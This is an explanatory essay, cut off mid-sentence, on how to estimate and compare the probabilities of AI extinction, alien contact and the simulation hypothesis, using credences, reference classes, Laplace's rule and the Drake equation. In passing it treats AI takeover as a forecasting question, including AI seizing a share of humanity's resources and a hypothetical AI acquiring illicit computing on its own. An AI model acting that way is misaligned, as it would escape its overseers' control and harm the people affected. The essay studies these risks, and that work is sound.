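# Comparing the risk of AI catastrophe with alien contact and the simulation hypothesis

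## What is being compared, and what a credence is

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare an AI catastrophe with two other speculative claims, that humanity will encounter aliens and that we are living in a computer simulation. Sceptics use the comparison to make AI risk seem less credible. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asks whether anyone would take seriously an unsupported forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, to make the point that attaching a number to such an event proves nothing. Writers who are worried about AI use the comparison to raise alarm, arguing that if a more capable civilisation were on its way to Earth, nobody would treat doubt about its arrival date as a reason for calm.

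Both arguments compare probabilities, which can easily belong to quite different kinds of event. "Aliens" can mean anything from bacteria in another galaxy to an invasion fleet, and "AI doom" is nearly as broad.

### Credences, odds and evidence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it, and a reasonable person's credences in a full set of rival possibilities add up to 1 (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Odds express a credence as a ratio of "for" to "against", so a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and 0.001 is odds of 1 to 999.

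Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a colleague is in the office today. This is your prior, the credence you hold before seeing the next piece of evidence, and it equals odds of 1 to 4. You then see that her light is on. It is on 90% of the time when she is in, and 30% of the time when she is out because the cleaners forget to turn it off. The evidence is therefore three times as probable if she is in as if she is out, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so your posterior, the credence you hold after seeing the light, is about 43%.

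With a prior of 0.1%, the same lit window would have raised your credence to about 0.3%. A likelihood ratio of 3 roughly triples a credence near zero but still leaves it tiny, which matters a good deal for claims about aliens.

We have a record of past days for the light in the office, but no such record for the twenty-first century, and nobody can rerun the century a thousand times to count how often AI causes a catastrophe. The usual way to give a one-off probability meaning is through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out an analysis in which your credence in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If your credence is 3%, your fair price for a ticket that pays £100 is £3.

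Your prices have to be consistent with each other. Suppose your prices are £3 for a £100 ticket on human extinction from AI by 2100, £2 for extinction from anything else, and only £4 for extinction from any cause. Someone sells you the first two tickets for £5 and buys the third from you for £4. You lose £1 whatever happens, because you collect £100 and owe £100 if extinction happens, and no ticket pays out if it doesn't. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability.

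Nobody would collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, and we can infer very little about his beliefs from his willingness to place it. A bet on the simulation hypothesis may never be settled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out that a bet cannot reveal someone's probability for a claim that nobody can verify. The usual fix is to ask what price you would consider fair to both sides, whether or not anyone places the bet. On that reading, a 3% credence in AI extinction means being as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 in which three are red.

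Your buying price may also be well below your selling price. If you would pay no more than £1 for the ticket but refuse to sell it for under £5, your credence is better described as a range than as a point. This is often true for all three claims here.

None of this makes a credence correct. A credence is a fact about the person who holds it, and the sceptical essay is right that it carries no authority until we see the reasoning behind it, much of which the number hides. In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post about the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's dislike of such figures, one commenter compares a stated probability to an average. Two people can both report "seven" after averaging entirely different numbers, and they will probably think they agree.

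### Which AI event

People discussing AI risk often quote a figure called p(doom), the probability of doom. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, there is no standard method for calculating it, and "doom" generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. Because these outcomes differ, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as several possible endpoints. If a small population survives, humanity is not extinct in the biological sense. Permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over their future and the means of regaining it, need not begin with a disaster.

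The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants in 2022, defined AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000, and AI catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Both terms have those meanings in the rest of this report. The five-year limit is strict. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, the Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but might not meet the limit because they took decades.

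The probability depends heavily on how severe an outcome must be to count. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the AI experts' median forecasts for 2100 as 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. The first is four times the second, even though the cause, deadline and group of forecasters are the same.

Loss of control is a third event, which people regularly mistake for extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he splits the figure into a 50% chance that we build something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance that, if we do, we fail to stay in charge of our future (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). Many people could survive that outcome. Hadshar notes that Ord's definition,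 the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is broader than the tournament's, and that his estimate runs to 2120.

Even careful writers blur this distinction. *The Extinction Tournament* presents Ord's total for all causes, about one in six, as a chance of "extinction by 2100" and calls it sixteen times the figure given by the tournament's superforecasters (people with top records in short-range forecasting). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes Ord's number in the same way. The sixteenfold gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from asking two different questions, and you can't work out from the ratio alone how much each contributes.

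People also use p(doom) with different deadlines. The post *Stop talking about p(doom)* reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future, while one commenter finds that most discussions concern the next ten years or less. Someone who expects today's language models to stall, and some later kind of AI to be hard to control, can consistently give a low probability of doom by 2030 and a high one by 2100.

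A dispute about AI risk can look nearly settled when the question covers a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptical and concerned forecasters, after working together on their disagreement, were still about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. For severe harm within the next thousand years, meaning extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

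A figure may also be conditional on advanced AI being built. Ord gives 20% on that condition and 10% without it, so treating one figure as the other doubles or halves the risk. In a follow-up survey to the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100, supposing that artificial general intelligence (AGI, here roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour) exists by 2070. *The Extinction Tournament* compares this with the 0.38% for AI extinction that the whole group of superforecasters had given earlier. But Hadshar shows that the people who answered the follow-up had an unconditional median of 0.225%, so the supposition more than quadrupled their figure. Even this comparison is inexact, because the follow-up asked about extinction without naming AI as the cause.

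The last ambiguity is how much effort to reduce the danger an estimate assumes. Ord's one in ten already allows for the efforts he expects humanity to make, and he has written that his numbers would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. The post on Yudkowsky recommends separating p(doom) "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from p(doom) all things considered. One reply objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could greatly overstate the danger. That seems a good reason not to quote the number as a forecast, though the conditional question is still a fair way to ask how hard the problem is. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that an unconditioned figure makes the risk look like a constant of physics. The risk from AI depends on what we decide,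 unlike whether there is life on other planets.

An estimate of AI risk is usable only if readers know which outcome it covers, by what date, whether it is conditional on advanced AI being built, and what it assumes about efforts to prevent that outcome. Most of the figures people cite leave out at least one of these details.

### Which aliens

"Alien contact" covers at least four claims: that life exists elsewhere in the universe, that we will detect a signal, that visitors are already here, and that a hostile force will arrive. Whether we detect a signal depends on our telescopes as well as on the aliens. Only the arrival of a hostile force resembles an AI catastrophe.

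There is unusually good data on whether scientists think alien life exists. *Surveys of the Scientific Community on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Life* (Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, *Nature Astronomy*, 2025) reports four surveys from early 2024. Of the 521 astrobiologists who replied, 86.6% agreed that alien life, even if only of a simple sort, is likely to exist somewhere in the universe. Fewer than 2% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Agreement fell to 67.4% for organisms significantly larger and more complex than bacteria, and to 58.2% for intelligence comparable or superior to ours, where 10.2% disagreed.

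People who already believe in alien life may be more likely to become astrobiologists, which could bias a survey of the field. To test this, Vickers and colleagues sent the first statement to scientists in other fields, and 88.4% of the 534 who answered agreed. But these scientists were more likely than astrobiologists to disagree strongly (2.4% against 0.4%).

These percentages are shares of people, not credences. The statement includes the word "likely", so respondents with credences of 60% and 99% would both tick "agree". Agreement could reach 100% even if every astrobiologist had a credence of only 60%. Vickers and colleagues also warn that their consensus should not by itself produce high confidence, because the evidence behind it is thin and mostly indirect. They settle on "moderate confidence, at least".

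The survey's 58.2% bears only on whether aliens exist, which is one of several requirements for an invasion. "Somewhere in the universe" includes galaxies from which no ship could reach us in the lifetime of our species. An invasion by 2100 also requires the aliens to be close enough, to travel, to arrive within this window of about 75 years, and to mean harm or cause it. Raising the credence that they exist from 0.6 to 1 increases the chance of invasion by two-thirds, which hardly matters if the other factors multiply to one in a billion.

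Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, sorts the dangers by whether aliens are absent, elsewhere but not yet here, or already here. He takes exotic possibilities seriously, including a radio message carrying a hostile AI program, but calls the risk of an "alien invasion" minuscule. He reasons that a wave of self-replicating alien probes could arrive at any time over billions of years, so the chance in any one year is small. Drawing on work on other cosmic disasters, he estimates that such events are unlikely to happen more than once in a billion years. That rate would make the chance over 78 years at most about one in 13 million. The figure is uncertain because it rests on an analogy between alien probes and natural catastrophes. Still, an astrobiologist can consistently think that intelligent aliens are likely to exist and not worry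 about them coming here.

Turchin also points out that finding no sign of aliens could be bad news, because one explanation is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. A lower credence in aliens therefore doesn't necessarily imply a lower credence in catastrophe.

### The simulation hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) distinguishes it from his simulation argument. The argument's conclusion is only that at least one of three claims is true, and the hypothesis is one of the three, so you can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Bostrom assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but tends to avoid giving a number, partly because a number could suggest more precision than he has.

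The simulation hypothesis is about where we already are. It has no deadline and does not describe a disaster. When asked what we should do if it is true, Bostrom first answers that we should do much the same as if it were false, including brushing our teeth. The hypothesis is therefore an odd thing to compare with human extinction from AI by 2100, which is a disaster with a deadline.

### Putting figures on a common scale

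Where two figures do describe the same event over different periods, a yearly rate puts them on one scale. If the chance in each year is r, independently of other years, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)^n. A total risk P over n years therefore corresponds to

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* applies this formula to the tournament's forecasts, with n = 78 for the years 2023 through 2100. The AI experts' 3% becomes about 0.039% a year, or one in 2,600. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 0.0049% a year, or one in 20,000. For risks this small, dividing by 78 gives almost the same answer (3% ÷ 78 = 0.038%).

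The start date matters a little because it changes how many years the risk is spread over. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where in March 2026 the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Over the roughly 74 years remaining, those 3 points come to about 0.041% a year. By the same method, Ord's 10% over a hundred years becomes about 8% over eighty. This method can't convert his estimate for loss of control into one for extinction.

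A constant yearly rate fits asteroid risk, because the same physical process runs every year, but it fits AI risk poorly. AI risk depends on what the systems can do, how widely people deploy them and how good the safeguards are, and all of these change. If the danger comes from a transition to smarter-than-human AI, as Ord thinks, the yearly risk should be close to zero long before the transition, rise steeply around it, and perhaps fall again if humanity is still in control afterwards.

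The tournament's own forecasts don't fit a constant rate either. The participants also gave figures for 2030 and 2050, and the medians that Hadshar reports imply roughly these yearly rates of AI extinction:

| Period | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.0025% | 0.00001% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.054% | 0.0015% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.039% | 0.0070% |
| Constant rate matching the 2100 figure | 0.039% | 0.0049% |

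Differences between group medians are only a crude guide to what any one forecaster believed. The experts' yearly rate rises about twentyfold after 2030. If the superforecasters had assumed a constant rate of 0.0049% a year, their median for AI extinction by 2030 would have been about 0.04%. Their actual median was 0.0001%, nearly four hundred times lower. A yearly rate is therefore fine for checking whether two totals are roughly similar, but it is a bad way to estimate the risk in any particular year.

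Converting a credence into a yearly rate makes no sense for the simulation hypothesis. If someone has a credence of 20% that we are in a simulation, the formula gives 0.29% a year over 78 years, but that rate doesn't measure anything, because whether we are in a simulation doesn't change from year to year, even if new evidence changes the credence. The same is true of life elsewhere in the universe, if the question is whether it exists now. A yearly rate could apply to an event connected with the simulation hypothesis, such as the simulators switching us off or, in Bostrom's example, opening a window in front of us to announce that we are simulated.

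## Choosing a base rate for something that has never happened

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a reference class of past cases they judge similar. AI has never driven humanity extinct, no alien fleet has ever arrived, and nobody has a set of universes to classify as simulated or real. We can still learn something from a count of zero, but how much depends on which cases we count, and people can choose the reference class that gives the answer they want.

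### The reference class problem

Suppose a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons wants to know her chance of living to 80. Women her age have one survival rate, smokers her age have a lower one, and marathon runners her age presumably have a higher one. She could use the narrower class of 60-year-old women who smoke and run marathons, but there may be only a handful on record. If she keeps narrowing the class until she is its only member, she has no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

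Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability face versions of it as well. If a probability is a physical tendency, we have to specify what has that tendency, such as a woman, a smoker or a runner. If it is a degree of belief, a person who wants her beliefs to follow frequencies still has to choose which frequencies. She can avoid this choice by requiring only that her credences be consistent, but then she has no reason to prefer 3% to 30%. Calling p(doom) "just my credence" therefore doesn't solve the problem.

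*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts Hájek's generalisation and concludes that the real difficulty is knowing which objective considerations should constrain a credence. An insurer can tolerate that difficulty because it makes thousands of predictions and can check them against results. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Human extinction is an individual case, so those tools cannot solve the problem there.

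### A hundred inventions and a dozen successors

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives two reference classes for AI. The first is major inventions. There have been about a hundred since agriculture and none killed humanity, so the base rate of extinction is about 0%. The second is more intelligent species succeeding earlier human-like ones, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. This has happened about a dozen times, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, so the base rate is about 100%.

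Writers on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, describes a three-way disagreement over which class self-improving AI belongs to. One forum user put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, with an alleged success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson put it among four past jumps in the speed of growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky would put it with the origin of life if he had to choose a class. He points out that whoever turns out to be right will be able to say afterwards that the event resembled his class all along.

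We can at least replace the 0% and the 100% with something better. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every underlying rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s disasters in n trials, the probability of a disaster in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no disasters in 100 inventions, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one will be disastrous. The estimate isn't zero because a clean record is compatible with many rates. Even if 4.5% of inventions were fatal, a run of 100 safe ones would occur about one time in a hundred. For the successor species, with 12 replacements in 12 trials, the same rule gives 13/14, or about 93%.

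The 1% depends on how we divide up history. Sorting the hundred inventions into ten families gives 1/12, about 8%, while counting years gives a far lower figure. After n trials without a disaster, the rule puts the chance of at least one in the next m trials at m/(n + m + 1). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the chance of extinction from any cause in the next 78 years comes to about 0.04%.

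The rule also requires the trials to be alike. Most major inventions could not have killed everyone however badly people used them, so the safety of the plough is little evidence about the safety of engineered viruses. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, but they could still cause a catastrophe, so the outcome of that trial is unknown. It is also doubtful that the trials are independent. Humanity may have survived all hundred inventions for a single reason, perhaps that none of them could act without us. In that case we have something closer to one observation than a hundred, and it is no evidence that a technology that can act without us is safe. The record is also biased, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it.

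A more basic problem with the successor class is that the fossil record may not support it. Of roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, there is a reasonably good case that *Homo sapiens* caused the extinction of only one, the Neanderthals. Climate change may explain most of the other extinctions, and some populations merged with their successors by interbreeding. Under Laplace's rule of succession, one case in 18 gives 2/20, or 10%. The 18 include species that never met *Homo sapiens*, so even that denominator is doubtful.

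### Alien visitors and the trouble with counting reports

We can also apply Laplace's rule to the claim that alien visitors are already here. If investigators had looked into a hypothetical 10,000 UFO reports and traced none to an alien craft, the rule would give a chance of 1/10,002, about 0.01%, that the next report comes from a real one. That seems suitably small, but the rule would also give a 50% chance that at least one of the next 10,000 reports does.

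It goes wrong because the reports all depend on one fact. If there are no visitors, every report has a mundane cause, and the ten-thousandth investigation cannot come out differently from the first. Laplace's starting assumption gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero, so it leaves out the possibility most people believe. (It also makes it about 50% likely that one of the next hundred major inventions kills everyone. Anyone who finds the UFO result silly should be wary of this one too.)

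A better calculation separates whether visitors exist from whether they would turn up in the reports. Suppose you start with a 1% credence that they are here, and think that if so, one investigated report in 1,000 would be traced to them. If they are here, the probability that none of 10,000 reports is traced to them is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%, so that result should lower your credence to about one in 2.2 million. If the visitors hide so well that only one report in a million would be traced to them, the same result should lower your credence only from 1% to 0.99%.

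Believers can make the opposite mistake by counting related reports as independent evidence. Suppose 500 of the reports remain unexplained, and each is 1.05 times as probable if visitors are here as if they aren't. Multiplying 1.05 by itself 500 times gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 40 billion, enough to convince almost anyone. But the multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent of each other once we know whether visitors are here, and a single bright planet or secret aircraft can produce hundreds of them. Treating each AI model released without disaster as another independent safe trial is the same mistake. If the models are safe only because they are too weak to take control, a thousand releases give us very little information about a stronger one.

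A hostile alien arrival by 2100 needs a different reference class. Animals have lived on Earth for at least 500 million years, and as far as we know, no arrival has wiped them out. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about one in 6 million for the next 78 years, not far from the one in 13 million that follows from Turchin's estimate. The first figure assumes that we haven't made an arrival more likely, for example by sending out radio signals.

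People have also proposed competing reference classes for the separate question of what aliens would do if they came. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson treats previous examples of contact as the obvious class. Someone asks in reply why the obvious method isn't to notice that contacts have become more peaceful as technology advanced, and to extrapolate to extremely peaceful aliens.

The simulation hypothesis has no trials, because nobody has ever checked whether a universe was simulated. With n = 0, Laplace's rule gives 1/2. Alexander also recommends 50% for a statement you are totally uncertain about, such as "are bloxors greeblic?" But the 50% comes entirely from posing the question as yes or no. If we list four possibilities (no simulation, one run by our descendants, one run by aliens, one run by something else) and treat them as equally likely, the chance that we are simulated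 becomes 75%. Bostrom's argument counts observers instead of universes, so the choice of reference class becomes a choice of which observers to count as "like us".

### Freitas-Groff's survey of classes for AI

The most thorough attempt to collect reference classes for AI is by the researcher Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which dates from 2023. He calls it a rough, non-academic exercise. His figures for human extinction within fifty years of superhuman AGI are:

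| Reference class | Range | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a more capable species appears | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Inventions that might have looked threatening | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI systems to date | 0–0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
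| Serious defects in consumer products | near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

His estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, with means of about 0.03% to 4%. At least one cell must be wrong, because the geometric mean for AI systems to date is higher than the largest estimate in its class. He considers that class uninformative about extinction anyway, because too few AI incidents have killed anyone to support an extrapolation to eight billion deaths.

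When there are no recorded disasters, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. For the invention class, Freitas-Groff uses a Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight than Laplace's on rates close to 0 and 1 and gives a probability of 1/(2 + 2n) after n safe trials. His results imply that he counted about 81 threatening inventions on one definition, nine when he grouped them into categories, and about seven on another definition. Those counts give 0.61%, 5% and 6.33%. None of the three includes a disaster, so the tenfold range comes entirely from how the inventions are counted. He thinks these figures are probably too high, since they ignore everything else we know, including humanity's long survival.

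The top row depends just as heavily on what counts as a trial. About half of all megafauna species (the largest animals) went extinct shortly after humans arrived, so the base rate is 50% if humans are the only relevant newcomer. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average across all eight is 6.25%. The average across some 450 primate species is 0.11%.

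He also collects reference classes for estimating the share of humanity's resources that a superhuman AGI would control. The results range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. These figures are mostly shares of resources, not probabilities of a takeover, and even an AI that controlled a large share might use it for our benefit.

### Which average to use

One of these resource classes is based on the share of other species' resources that a newly dominant species captures. Estimates of that share range from less than one part in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, about 425 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%.

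To compute the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each estimate to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n estimates, and converts the result back to a probability. One tiny estimate can greatly lower the result. For example, the geometric mean of 50% and one in ten billion is 0.001%, while the arithmetic mean is 25%. A single zero would make the result zero, so he replaces zeros with the next smallest value.

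The arithmetic mean is right when one of the estimates is correct and you don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts whose estimates are 1% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, your credence should be half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean is 3.2%.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when you are pooling the views of several forecasters who have each weighed everything they know. Suppose both experts then learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their credences rise from 1% and 10% to 2.9% and 25%, which average 14.0%. If you average first and then update, you get 14.9%, so the order affects the answer. With the geometric mean of odds, you get 9.1% either way. *Support for Geometric Pooling* cites a related result that when experts share a prior, a weighted arithmetic average cannot, except in trivial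 cases, match what a Bayesian would conclude by treating their opinions as evidence.

Reference classes such as "AI is like a new species" and "AI is like a new product" are more like rival assumptions than the opinions of forecasters who have each considered everything. That favours the arithmetic mean, provided the weights reflect how plausible each class is. The arithmetic mean is also the better choice for estimating an expected share of resources, so 5.99% is more suitable for that purpose than 0.0141%. Neither average is much use without the range. Across all his extinction classes, the fifty-year means are 3.75% and 0.032%, which differ by a factor of more than 100, whereas the medians of the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of only about eight.

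### Whether AI extinction has a class at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI catastrophe has no reference class, or set of similar past events, because it is an event like no other. They add that this is a matter of degree. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who says a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to several classes: failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Tetlock also defends using reference classes for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

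Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI extinction is much further from anything in the past. They think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is a good objection to taking a final probability from any one of these reference classes, but a weaker objection to using a class for one part of the problem, such as what tends to happen to a species once a far more capable one competes for its habitat. If uniqueness is a matter of degree, the natural response to a poor reference class is to give a wide range of probabilities, perhaps one too wide to justify a costly policy.

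The disagreement about how similar the cases must be is more than twenty years old. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that forecasting from past cases requires them to be nearly independent and drawn from the same distribution, and that this method therefore couldn't forecast when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that useful comparisons don't have to meet such a strict standard. For this situation, he proposed a reference class of past occasions when somebody predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it.

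In his 2010 essay, Yudkowsky argues that base rates work when a new case closely resembles many past ones. Suppose a student expects to finish an essay eight days early, but has made similar promises before and finished only a day or two before the deadline each time. We should expect the same again. Self-improving AI has no comparable set of past cases, so he would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

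Causal knowledge can substitute for an observed frequency. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as energy rises, and can extrapolate to impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. They say nobody has a comparable theory for AI. I think that is currently true, so we can use causal reasoning about AI to identify the relevant reference classes, but not yet to estimate a precise rate.

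### Whether the answer depends on the language

A 2026 forum essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, takes the objection further. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. It argues that the risk from AI, unlike the risk from asteroids, is not canonical, and would not be even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

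The argument treats a worldview as a programming language. On a standard approach in algorithmic information theory, the prior for a hypothesis halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. A hypothesis on which AI destroys us might be short in a language built around the difficulty of controlling AI, but long in one built around institutions that adapt to new technology. Suppose the dangerous hypotheses put the risk at 90% and the safe ones at 1%. If the dangerous ones are ten bits shorter in the first language, they start with odds of 1,024 to 1 and the overall risk is about 90%. If they are ten bits longer in the second, it is about 1%.

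Evidence normally reduces such differences in priors. But if both groups of hypotheses predict everything we have seen so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the priors stay the same. New events may even increase the disagreement. In the essay's hypothetical example, an AI model finds many unknown software flaws. One side takes this as a sign that capabilities are growing faster than control, and the other as a warning that will lead to regulation.

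One commenter replied that there is plenty of relevant evidence. Inhabitants of a planet that no large rock had ever struck could still use physics to work out what a moon-sized one would do, and people arguing about AI likewise appeal to checkable facts about algorithms and economics. The essayist answered that people dispute the mechanism in the AI case, whereas the planet's inhabitants agree on theirs, and that a large amount of evidence doesn't help unless it favours one side.

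This answer assumes that the rival views predict the same things until the catastrophe. The essay doesn't establish that, and its remedy suggests that it needn't be true. It recommends that the two sides agree in advance on some observable precursor, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and on which way it should move their estimates. If the sides expect such precursors at different rates, ordinary evidence can help decide between their views.

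The essay also argues that no finite observation can confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, because a recovery could always come later. This is a problem for broad definitions of existential catastrophe, but not for AI extinction as the XPT defined it, since one could in principle check whether the population had fallen below 5,000 by a given date.

The argument weakens the case for the simulation hypothesis more than the case for AI risk. If a simulation is perfect, its inhabitants see the same things they would see in an unsimulated world, so the likelihood ratio is 1 by definition and no observation can change the prior probability. Claims about aliens are easier to test, because telescope observations or close examination of a wreck could settle some of them.

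### A procedure

Anyone who wants a base rate for one of these claims should list several classes, including at least one that an opponent would choose, and write down the similarity that each one assumes. The similarity is usually where the disagreement lies. These are the classes worked through above, using Laplace's rule except where the table names Freitas-Groff:

| Claim | Class | Similarity it assumes | Result |
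|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 200,000 years of human existence | The next 78 years are like past ones | 0.04% (any cause) |
| AI extinction | 100 major inventions | Advanced AI is a typical invention | 1% |
| AI extinction | Freitas-Groff's nine categories of threatening invention | AI is about as dangerous as these were | 5% |
| AI extinction | A dozen successor species | AI will treat us as those species supposedly treated their predecessors | 93% |
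| Hostile alien arrival by 2100 | 500 million years of animal life | Nothing has made an arrival more likely | 1 in 6 million |
| Aliens already here | 10,000 investigated reports (hypothetical) | Each report is a separate trial | 0.01% per report |
| Simulation hypothesis | None | None | 50%, entirely from the prior |

The next step is to report the range of estimates and explain why any reference class gets extra weight. For AI extinction, the estimates run from 0.04% to 93%. I would give the 93% little weight because the historical evidence behind it is weak, which leaves a range from a few hundredths of a percent to perhaps 10%. That range is too wide to settle the argument over AI, but every figure in it is far above the estimate for a hostile alien arrival.

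The last step is to apply the same standard to all three claims. A sceptic who rejects successor species as a reference class for AI because AI is not an animal should also reject the hundred inventions, because a plough is not an agent. A worried writer who accepts successor species on a loose resemblance must also allow human conquest as a base rate for what visiting aliens would do. If the lack of a reference class is a reason not to give a probability for AI catastrophe, it is also a reason not to give one for the simulation hypothesis, whether 50% or one in a billion.

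## Building an estimate from its parts

Nothing in the historical record is similar enough to AI extinction or an alien landing to settle its probability, but some of the steps that would lead there are more familiar. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes this as one way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Researchers have used it to estimate the risk that experiments on enhanced flu viruses cause a pandemic, combining the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected with the chance that biosecurity then fails. Two teams put their own figures into the same simple model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

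The rule for multiplying is exact. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar means "given". The figure for the third step has to be its probability in a world where the first two have already happened. People find such a world hard to imagine, and many of the problems below start there.

### The Drake equation

The best-known estimate of this kind is about aliens. The astronomer Frank Drake proposed an equation for N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect:

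N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- R* is how many new stars form in the galaxy each year.
- f_p is the share of stars that have planets.
- n_e is how many habitable planets such a star has on average.
- f_l is the share of habitable planets where life begins.
- f_i is the share of living planets where intelligence develops.
- f_c is the share of intelligent civilisations that become detectable.
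- L is how many years they stay detectable.

The first six factors give the number of detectable civilisations that appear each year, and L turns that rate into a number present at any one time. (If ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, the shop holds five on average.)

Suppose five stars form each year, all of them have planets, and there is one habitable planet for every five systems. Life begins on half of those planets, intelligence develops on a tenth of the planets with life, a fifth of the intelligent species become detectable, and they stay detectable for 10,000 years. N is then 100. If life begins on only one habitable planet in a trillion and the other values stay the same, N falls to one five-billionth and we are almost certainly alone.

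*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that published values of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million, with nearly two-thirds above 100. If N were 100, the chance of there being no other civilisation in the galaxy would be about 4 in 10^44, yet we see no sign of one. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

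### Why the galaxy may well be empty

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. Their toy example has nine factors, which multiply to give p, the probability that a civilisation arises at any given star. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Taking the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine makes p one in a billion. With 100 billion stars we should expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of none is

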